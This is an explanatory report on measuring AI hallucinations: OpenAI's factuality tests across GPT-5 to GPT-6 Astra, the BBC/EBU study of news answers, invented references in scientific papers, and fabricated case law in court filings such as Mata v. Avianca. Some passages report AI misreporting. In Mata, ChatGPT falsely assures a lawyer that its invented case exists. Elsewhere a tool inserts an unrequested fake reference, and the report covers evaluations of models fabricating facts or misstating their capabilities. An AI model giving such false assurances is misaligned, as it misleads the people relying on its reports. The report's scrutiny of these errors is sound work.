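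To check the grader, OpenAI asked people to judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. Staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right and had caught more errors than the people had. But 75% is low for a test in which about 90% of claims are true. On a typical sample, a grader that approved every claim would agree about 90% of the time with a person who found one claim in ten false. The sample therefore probably contained unusually many disputed claims, but OpenAI does not describe it. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves because the same grader judged all four.

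The rates also apply only when browsing is enabled, and OpenAI notes that many requests from other companies' software reach its models without browsing. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of the questions wrongly, compared with its 4.5% rate on ChatGPT traffic. The lack of web access explains only part of the difference, because SimpleQA's questions are also much harder than typical prompts.

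### Why 9.6% of claims can mean 11.6% of responses

The two error rates for gpt-5-main, 9.6% of claims and OpenAI's figure of 11.6% of responses, seem too close together. With 5.9 correct claims per response, an average response contained about 6.5 claims, 0.63 of them false. If errors were independent, about 48% of responses would contain at least one false claim.

One reason is that the response rate leaves out minor errors. If an answer gets a film's release year slightly wrong and the grader calls that minor, the mistake raises the claim rate but not the response rate. The other is that errors cluster in some responses, while others, such as a rewritten email, have none.

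OpenAI does not publish the share of errors that were major, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributes. About one false claim in five would have to be major to produce the 11.6% if there were no clustering, and the share would be higher with clustering. The proportion of responses with an error of any size could be between 11.6% and 63%, the maximum possible with an average of 0.63 false claims per response. A user who cares about small errors, such as someone copying dates into a timeline, can't rely on the lower figure.

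The response rate also depends on how much a model writes. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the claim rate fell by 26% and the response rate by 44%. Part of the larger fall may reflect shorter answers, which have fewer places for a major error.

### The results after GPT-5

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 in December and used the same kind of test. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors. The December values below come from Aigazine, an AI news site.

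| Model and test | False claims | Responses with a major false claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tests. Its rate of false claims fell between them, but the share of its responses with a major error rose. OpenAI may have tested a newer version of the model in December, but that alone is unlikely to explain the change. If responses still contained about 7.5 claims each, a claim rate of 1.1% would mean 0.08 false claims per response. That is barely enough to put a major error in 7.3% of responses, even if every false claim were major and no response had two. The December responses therefore probably contained many more claims, either because they were longer or because the grader divided them more finely.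 Comparing August's 4.5% with December's 0.8% would attribute to GPT-5.2 a drop that mostly appears in GPT-5 Thinking too.

OpenAI also reported GPT-5.2's results by subject. With browsing enabled, the model's hallucination rate was below 1% in all five fields OpenAI examined, including current events and news.

The series stops there, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, has no factuality test among its baseline safety evaluations. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported a different test, built from conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because they made more claims. For example, a model that made 10 claims per answer and got 5% of them wrong would average about half an error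 per answer, and so would a successor that made 13 claims and got 4% wrong.

The 23% is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts were false, because GPT-5.5 cannot be right more than 100% of the time. OpenAI may have meant that false claims fell by 23%.

Later results use the same kind of conversation. In May, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. According to Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, the company reported that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on prompts about medicine, law and finance. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged error much less often. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)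 described a substantial further drop for Astra. Later that month, OpenAI reported similar findings for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

These comparisons suggest that the models are improving, but they don't give the error rate in ordinary use. OpenAI warns against reading them that way, since it chose the conversations for being prone to error. They have two further limits:

- Users can flag only the errors they notice. A false claim that nobody questioned, which may well do more harm, never enters the test.
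- The choice of conversations can favour a newer model. Each one is there because an earlier model got something wrong. A new model that made just as many mistakes overall, but on different questions, would still do better on this set.

OpenAI still uses automated judges to check representative conversations for deceptive behaviour, which includes fabricated facts. It estimated that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it described the rate of fabrication as very low and the judge for this category as relatively imprecise.

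OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores may measure how often the models misstate their own capabilities, rather than how often they make factual errors. They appear among the alignment results, and the announcement also describes Astra as three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2.

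The figure also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Within hours, Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. Both were back at their original values by the following evening. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. A few points is a large change when the rate is 4%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, so readers can't work out how much of the change might be noise.

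### What the broadcasters found

The outside measurement comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. All of them asked the same 30 questions, which had come from audiences, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and some added questions about local news. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

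Journalists at the broadcasters then rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on five criteria:

- Accuracy: whether the facts were right and any direct quotes matched the source.
- Sourcing: whether the cited source supported the claims.
- Opinion and fact: whether the answer made clear which was which.
- Editorialising: whether the answer added opinions or value judgements that the cited source did not contain.
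- Context: whether a reader without background knowledge would get a complete picture.

Of the 2,709 answers to the common questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Including minor issues, 81% of answers had at least one issue.

Many of the factual errors involved outdated information, even though the assistants could search the web. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but a month later ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in some answers. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Copilot also relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

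The results depended heavily on which questions were asked. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list with more settled facts and fewer developing stories would have produced a lower overall rate from the same assistants.

The assistants also declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier study. Uncertainty is common in news, and the journalists often wanted an answer to make clear what nobody yet knew. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini instead replied that they had not been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

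### Gemini and the problem of sources

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant. Nearly all of the difference was in sourcing:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four chatbots had significant accuracy issues in between 18% and 22% of their answers. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant issue would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

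Gemini gave no link to a specific article or other item in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it attributed information to a source incorrectly or in a way that nobody could check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini presented its explanation as coming from CBC News, but none of its five links led there. The EBU suggests that the wording of the questions may have contributed, because it included a request to use a particular broadcaster, which Gemini may have met only by mentioning the name. Most people don't add such a request, so the 72% may overstate how often they would see the problem.

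An answer with a sourcing failure may still be true, but the reader cannot use its sources to check it. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that suggest research but do not support the text. Links matter more when readers already trust the answer. In a separate BBC survey, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

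### Whether the assistants had improved

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in that test to 37% of 237 in the later one, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Much of that fall came from Gemini, whose share dropped from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

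The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which also included some new questions. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, which may be why its accuracy did not change.

The broadcasters are independent of the AI companies but not neutral. Chatbots compete with them for readers, and the EBU wants developers to give publishers more control over their content. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The journalists also judged how assistants had used their own employers' work, which makes them well placed to spot a distorted quote but may make them stricter than an ordinary reader about missing credit.

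### Comparing the two measurements

OpenAI and the broadcasters tested GPT-4o at about the same time, so their results for it are more comparable than the headline figures. The table starts with the broadcasters' overall result and ends with OpenAI's lowest.

| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 45% | Answers from four assistants with any significant issue (EBU) |
| 36% | ChatGPT answers with any significant issue (EBU) |
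| 18–22% | Answers with a significant accuracy issue, range across the four assistants (EBU) |
| 20.6% | GPT-4o responses with a major false claim (OpenAI) |
| 11.6% | gpt-5-main responses with a major false claim (OpenAI) |
| 4.8% | gpt-5-thinking responses with a major false claim (OpenAI) |

OpenAI and the broadcasters both found errors in about one answer in five for the same model and roughly the same kind of error. The rest of the gap between their figures comes from Gemini's poor sourcing, the broadcasters' wider definition of a problem and OpenAI's newer models.

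The two error rates could match partly by luck, because the journalists counted misquotation as an accuracy problem and asked about news, while OpenAI's prompts covered whatever people bring to ChatGPT. Still, the match is some evidence that OpenAI's grader was not especially lenient. News questions are probably harder than average prompts, so a lenient grader should have given GPT-4o a clearly lower error rate than the journalists did.

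OpenAI's later result for news, below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, is not comparable with the broadcasters' 20%. OpenAI's figure appears to be a rate per claim, and across all subjects GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 0.8% per claim while 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. The figure is also for a reasoning model with browsing, whereas the broadcasters tested the free default version. A grader that checks only whether claims are true will also pass a correct answer that links to the wrong article.

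Only OpenAI can draw a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, because they are private. But OpenAI also decides how to grade them and whether to publish the result, and its cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra give no factual error rate for typical prompts. The broadcasters can publish their questions and the answers they objected to, and they can judge sourcing and context in languages their staff speak, but they cannot tell how often ordinary users run into these problems. The EBU has asked developers to publish results regularly by language and market, which would provide some of the missing information. An outside auditor with access to a random sample of conversations could provide more.

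Neither measurement gives a current error rate for chatbots as of December 2026. The broadcasters tested models that are now well out of date, and OpenAI's newer results suggest that its current models make fewer factual errors. Those results don't show whether links have become more reliable. In 2025, about a quarter of ChatGPT's news answers had a significant sourcing problem, so a reader who plans to rely on such an answer has good reason to open the linked article and check that it supports the claim.

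## Invented references in scientific papers

A reference in a scientific paper either leads to a real work or does not, whereas a journalist has to judge whether a chatbot's answer about the news lacks context. Public catalogues list most of the research literature, so software can check millions of references. Science is therefore one of the few fields where researchers can count the hallucinations that people failed to catch.

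*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It estimates that 146,932 invented references entered four large archives in 2025. Other audits report very different rates, mostly because they count different things.

### Looking up 111 million references

Three of the archives, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the team used a random tenth of the recent ones. The papers date from 2020 to 2025.

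The study looked for references whose titles match no existing work. The software took five steps:

1. Extract each reference from the paper and pick out its title.
2. Search for the title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
3. Use a language model to remove references that probably weren't academic works, such as news articles. This cut the unmatched share to 2.33%.
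4. Extract the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeat the search. This left 1.54%.
5. Look up the rest on Google Scholar, and accept a reference if there is a clear match or if several papers cite a work with that title.

The 1.54% left after the fourth step is about 1.7 million references, far too many to check by hand. Many of them are real works that the catalogues don't list, or real titles that the software misread. Such failures were already common before anyone used ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't judge single references. They measure how far the unmatched share has risen above its level before 2023:

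$$\text{estimated invented share}=u_t-u_0$$

Here $u_t$ is the unmatched share in month $t$ and $u_0$ is the earlier baseline. If 1.0% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% are now, 1,400 of 100,000 new references would be unmatched. The method would count 400 of them as inventions without identifying which ones. Misread titles and obscure works don't affect this estimate if they are as common now as before.

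A correction by another researcher shows why individual references need careful checking. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdraws an earlier claim that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models led nowhere. The original software had read the references from PDF files, where a lost space could join a valid identifier to the next word and break it. İlter went back to the papers' source files, checked the doubtful cases by hand, and found that only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented. The first version had flagged none of those 13.

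### The rates in August 2025

The unmatched share was roughly flat until late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025 the estimates were:

| Archive | Main fields | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
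| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The total of 146,932 for the year assumes that the trends up to August continued until December, so a third of the year is a projection. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total, and its number is scaled up from the one-in-ten sample.

The invented references behind these averages were spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few fraudulent ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, the heavily affected share rose by 2.0 points, but the lightly affected share grew much more. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happens because researchers ask a model for references, get a mixture of real and invented ones, and don't check them all.

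İlter's results look more concentrated, since two of the 50 surveys contained 11 of the 13 invented references. But even the worst survey had only seven among its 336 references, about 2%, so a reader who checked ten at random would probably have found no invented ones.

Papers with invented references tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers. Small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large ones. When an invented reference named a real researcher, that researcher tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references.

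### Why other audits give different rates

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published a separate audit of PubMed Central in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked references that carried an identifier, a code that leads to the cited work's catalogue record. If the record did not match the reference, they searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none had it. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

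These rates are far below those of Zhao and colleagues, even for the same archive. At the end of 2025, the *Lancet* audit was finding about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated, about a twentieth of the 0.27% in the table.

The references that the *Lancet* audit left out could explain most of this gap. It checked 97.1 million of about 125.6 million references, and the rest had no usable identifier. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so inventions should be more common in the unchecked group. If about 1.1% of the unchecked references were invented, the two rates would agree. The audit was also designed to avoid false accusations. In validation, 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, but, as Practical Neurology notes, it did not estimate how many fabrications the software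 missed. The rise that Zhao and colleagues measured may also include real works that their software couldn't find, which would explain some of the gap.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, report higher percentages because they count papers instead of references. They examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Software flagged suspicious references in 2,950 papers, and they checked each of these by hand, stopping once they found one invented reference. They found 295 affected papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The 275 were 2.6% of the 2025 papers, and the share reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last conference of the year.

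If each paper has 40 references, one invented reference per 1,000 can affect up to 4% of papers. The count is a lower bound because the software considered only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the conferences.

### Whether AI is the cause

*GhostCite* (2026) reports tests of 13 language models, which invented between 14% and 95% of the references they supplied, depending on the model. A model can also add a reference that nobody asked for. Topaz told 林, a Chinese business reporter, that an AI tool had inserted a fake reference into a commentary while polishing the text (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026). Topaz had checked the references but missed the fake one, which a journal editor caught.

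To link the wider rise to AI, Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of abstracts. arXiv subfields with more AI use tended to have more invented references. The correlation was 0.44, which means that AI use statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers showed the same pattern. The correlation could also reflect something else, such as an influx of inexperienced authors into the fields where AI is most popular.

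The timing is harder to explain without AI, although the steepest rise came about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute this delay to the 100 to 200 days between a biomedical paper's submission and its publication. Publication time can't explain the same pattern on arXiv, where papers usually appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the growth came when AI tools began to search for literature and generate citations automatically.

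The main rival explanation is that some of the references are to real works missing from the catalogues. The baseline corrects for these works only if their share of references stays constant, and authors may now cite more new preprints and technical reports than they used to. An increase of four unlisted works per 1,000 references could account for arXiv's whole estimate. But the increase would have had to begin in all four archives at about the same time, after years of stability, and be greatest in papers that show signs of AI writing. Unlisted works may inflate the estimate somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

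People made citation errors before AI, and earlier reviews found mistakes in about a quarter of references in medical journals. These mistakes usually involve a wrong detail about a real work, such as its page number. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined computing education papers published from 2021 to early 2026 to test whether invented references also predate AI. Most of the references that first looked suspicious had innocent explanations, including faults in the publisher's database. The study confirmed 30 invented references, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. If carelessness alone produced them, some should have appeared in the earlier years.

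AI is probably the main cause of the rise, but the evidence doesn't show where any particular reference came from. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed on Google Scholar, where an author could copy it without using AI. Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one year, with 15 fabricated references on unrelated topics. Paper mills may use AI too, so the two explanations overlap.

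### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before they appear, though they don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were inventions, which the study puts at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references passed moderation.

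These figures are compatible because moderators reject relatively few papers. If they turned away one manuscript in 17, and those manuscripts had invented references at 4.5 times the usual rate, the rejected manuscripts would still contain only about a fifth of all invented references. The rest would go online.

Peer review removed few of the remaining hallucinated references. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The share of invented references that survived could be lower, because some unmatched references are real works that a journal would rightly keep. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had clearly lower rates than the rest, and the least influential tenth had higher ones, but rates did not vary consistently with influence among the journals in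 between.

When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted. Fabricated references were also 57% more common in review articles than in other papers. Clinical guidelines draw on reviews, so a doctor may follow advice based partly on a study that doesn't exist.

### What automated checkers catch and miss

Free tools can now check a reference list in much the same way as the large audits. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from wrong identifiers to works they could not verify.

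| Tool | Problem references flagged, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. At that rate, a paper with 40 sound references would get about 20 false alarms. HalluCiteChecker would give about 11, but it missed nearly half of the problems. Three documents are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but they show that an editor can't reject a paper based on a tool's results alone.

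A paper with several flagged references is more likely to contain an invented one than a paper with a single flag. In the conference study by Sakai and colleagues, only about 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained an invention, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Misread titles seldom occur several times in one paper, so an editor with limited time could start with the papers that have the most flags. However, this shortcut would miss the two thirds of affected papers that had only one or two flags.

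Some inventions are hard to catch because parts of them are real. Of the 30 that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 attached a real title to false details, always including at least one false author. A tool that searches only for titles would accept these, and so would the method of Zhao and colleagues, which is one reason they consider their estimate a lower bound. Checking identifiers can also fail, since two of İlter's 13 inventions carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. Comparing author names helps, but it raises many false alarms. In İlter's audit, 67 references had a familiar title and the wrong authors, and only four were inventions.

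A language model is no substitute for a database when checking references. In *GhostCite*, models judged whether references were valid with an average accuracy of 38%, worse than tossing a coin. The databases are also becoming less reliable, because Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that exist only as citations in other papers. Zhao and colleagues' software accepts a title if several papers cite it, so it will accept an invented title once enough authors have copied it.

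None of these checks shows whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues believe miscitations of this kind are more common than invented titles. To find a miscitation, a person or software has to read both the citing paper and the cited one.

### New rules at arXiv and the journals

arXiv has tightened its rules in three ways. It first stopped accepting computer science review papers that no journal or conference had published, citing the amount of AI-generated text in them. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, reports that AI-generated text was indeed more common in reviews, but that other kinds of paper accounted for almost six times as many AI-generated papers.

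In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their work before arXiv will. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the policy on X, and the librarian Aaron Tay points out that it did not appear on a formal arXiv page. One reaction appears in the headline of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. A ban can deter careless authors only if someone finds their mistakes, and most invented references had been passing moderation.

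Since 1 October, arXiv has also limited each author to two submissions a month, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years, and moderators were struggling to keep up. The limit may give them more time for each paper, but it doesn't add a check on references.

Some publishers check references. Sabine Kleinert, who is responsible for research integrity at the *Lancet* journals, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that software screens references when a paper arrives and that editors reject papers with inappropriate hallucinated citations. Kleinert added that the tools still can't reliably detect the most convincing fakes. The ACM, a large computing society and publisher, says integrity problems caused by AI may lead to retraction.

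ACL checked the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 conference before publishing them and found that more than 100 cited works that do not exist.

In late November, the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The large audits can't show whether this is true, because their data end in February 2026 at the latest, before arXiv introduced its ban.

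## Invented authorities in court filings

Lawyers also support their arguments with references to authorities, mostly statutes and earlier court decisions. In the United States and England, a lower court must usually follow what a higher court has decided, so an invented decision could change the result of a case. Unlike most scientific papers, a court filing has an opponent with good reason to check its references, yet invented authorities still get through.

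### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

According to Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Steven Schwartz, who did the legal research, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and later prompts asked for cases in which a court had said so. ChatGPT supplied summaries and excerpts of decisions, six of which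 did not exist.

- **1 March:** The firm filed its argument. Peter LoDuca signed it, because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style and looked up none of the cases.
- **15 March:** Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the filing.
- **11 and 12 April:** After the court's own search failed, Castel ordered LoDuca to supply copies of nine decisions.
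- **25 April:** LoDuca signed a statement, which Schwartz had written, attaching eight of the nine. ChatGPT had never produced full opinions, so the six invented ones were only excerpts.
- **25 May:** With the court now threatening penalties, the lawyers admitted for the first time that ChatGPT had made up the cases.

A careful reader of the excerpts would have had doubts. "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese but becomes Anish Varghese's claim over a flight he missed because of overbooking. "Petersen v. Iran Air" cites itself as a precedent. Schwartz had searched for "Varghese" and failed to find it, but testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. He also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. This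 reply gave no independent evidence, because the same model had invented the case.

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single $5,000 penalty. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith largely because the lawyers stood by the cases after Avianca challenged them. He wrote that if they had admitted what they had done in March or April, "the record now would look quite different".

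According to a footnote in the order, only one of the real authorities in the same filing fully supported the point for which the lawyers cited it, and one other partly supported its point. Checking only that each case existed would have missed this problem.

### What the database of cases counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party relied on material hallucinated by AI. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed, and describes this as a judgement call.

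The total was about 120 in May 2025, 206 that July (NPR, 2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. The legal software vendor Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. Most cases worldwide involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

Each entry sorts the errors into invented decisions, false quotations and real decisions that a party misrepresented. The entry for *Mata* lists ten invented decisions, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions. The ten probably include invented cases cited inside the "Varghese" excerpt. Other entries are quite different, such as one from Brazil in which a court fined a lawyer over a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT. The total therefore counts court decisions about AI errors, not invented authorities.

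A running total can only rise, so the pace of additions is more informative. The database grew by about four cases a day between July 2025 and May 2026, and by about five a day from then until October. That increase is much gentler than the totals suggest, though some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

Even the pace does not show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. The number of new cases depends on three things:

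$$\text{cases}=\text{AI-assisted filings}\times\text{share with errors}\times\text{share of those that courts expose}$$

Suppose people make 100,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, 1% of them contain an invented authority, and courts expose a tenth of those. The database gains 100 cases. If people make 400,000 such filings the next year, 0.5% contain an invented authority, and courts expose a fifth of those, the database gains 400. The number of cases added each year has quadrupled, although the error rate has halved.

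AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably increased too, since judges and opponents now know what to look for. But a judge who spots a false citation can ignore it, leaving no record for the database, and Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were many more cases than he had found. The large share of self-represented people is also hard to interpret. They may make more errors than lawyers or just submit more of the filings that rely on AI.

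### An error rate for legal research tools

To measure an error rate, researchers have to start with a known set of questions. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three commercial tools that search legal databases before they answer. LexisNexis had advertised its tool's linked citations as "100% hallucination-free". The team registered the questions in advance, so that it could not pick ones that the tools were known to fail:

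- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exams.
- 70 concerned a particular place or time, such as issues on which courts disagree.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false assumption about the law.

The researchers graded every response by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it declined to answer or gave correct information without citing a source. Another grader independently marked 48 of the responses, and the two sets of grades agreed 85% of the time.

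| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

With about 200 questions, chance could move the hallucination rates by about six percentage points either way. All three tools did better than GPT-4 without a database. Practical Law's rate of 17% was similar to Lexis's only because it gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, nearly half of Practical Law's contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis's.

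Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis. If Westlaw's errors had occurred independently and at Lexis's rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained at least one. Length can therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### How a real case comes to support a false statement

These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. Either the search or the writing can go wrong while the citation still leads to a real case.

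The search can return the wrong material because similar wording does not always mean similar law. A question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, led Lexis+ AI to a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When asked about the opinions of Luther Wilgarten, a fictional judge, the tool returned a real decision by another judge in a case where one of the parties was called Luther.

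The model can also misread the right material. A court opinion describes what each side argued and what other courts decided before it gives its ruling, and the model can confuse the three. In one answer, Westlaw's tool presented a company's promise to its users as a finding by the court. In another, it cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the Court held.

Even an accurate summary can be out of date. Lexis+ AI described a California decision as good law and supported this by citing the case that had overruled it. General retrieval tests often assume that every document in the database is true and applicable, which is not so in law.

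The tools failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis's and 61% of Westlaw's. A better search engine would have helped Lexis more than Westlaw. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because to catch one a lawyer has to open the source, understand it and check that it is still good law. Doing that for every claim uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

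### The vendors' objections and a newer test

The first version of Stanford's study of AI legal research tools compared Lexis with Practical Law, which draws on how-to guides, rather than with Westlaw's main research tool. Critics called this comparison unfair, as LawSites reported in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters, which owns both Westlaw and Practical Law, had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. It granted access after the first results came out, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three products.

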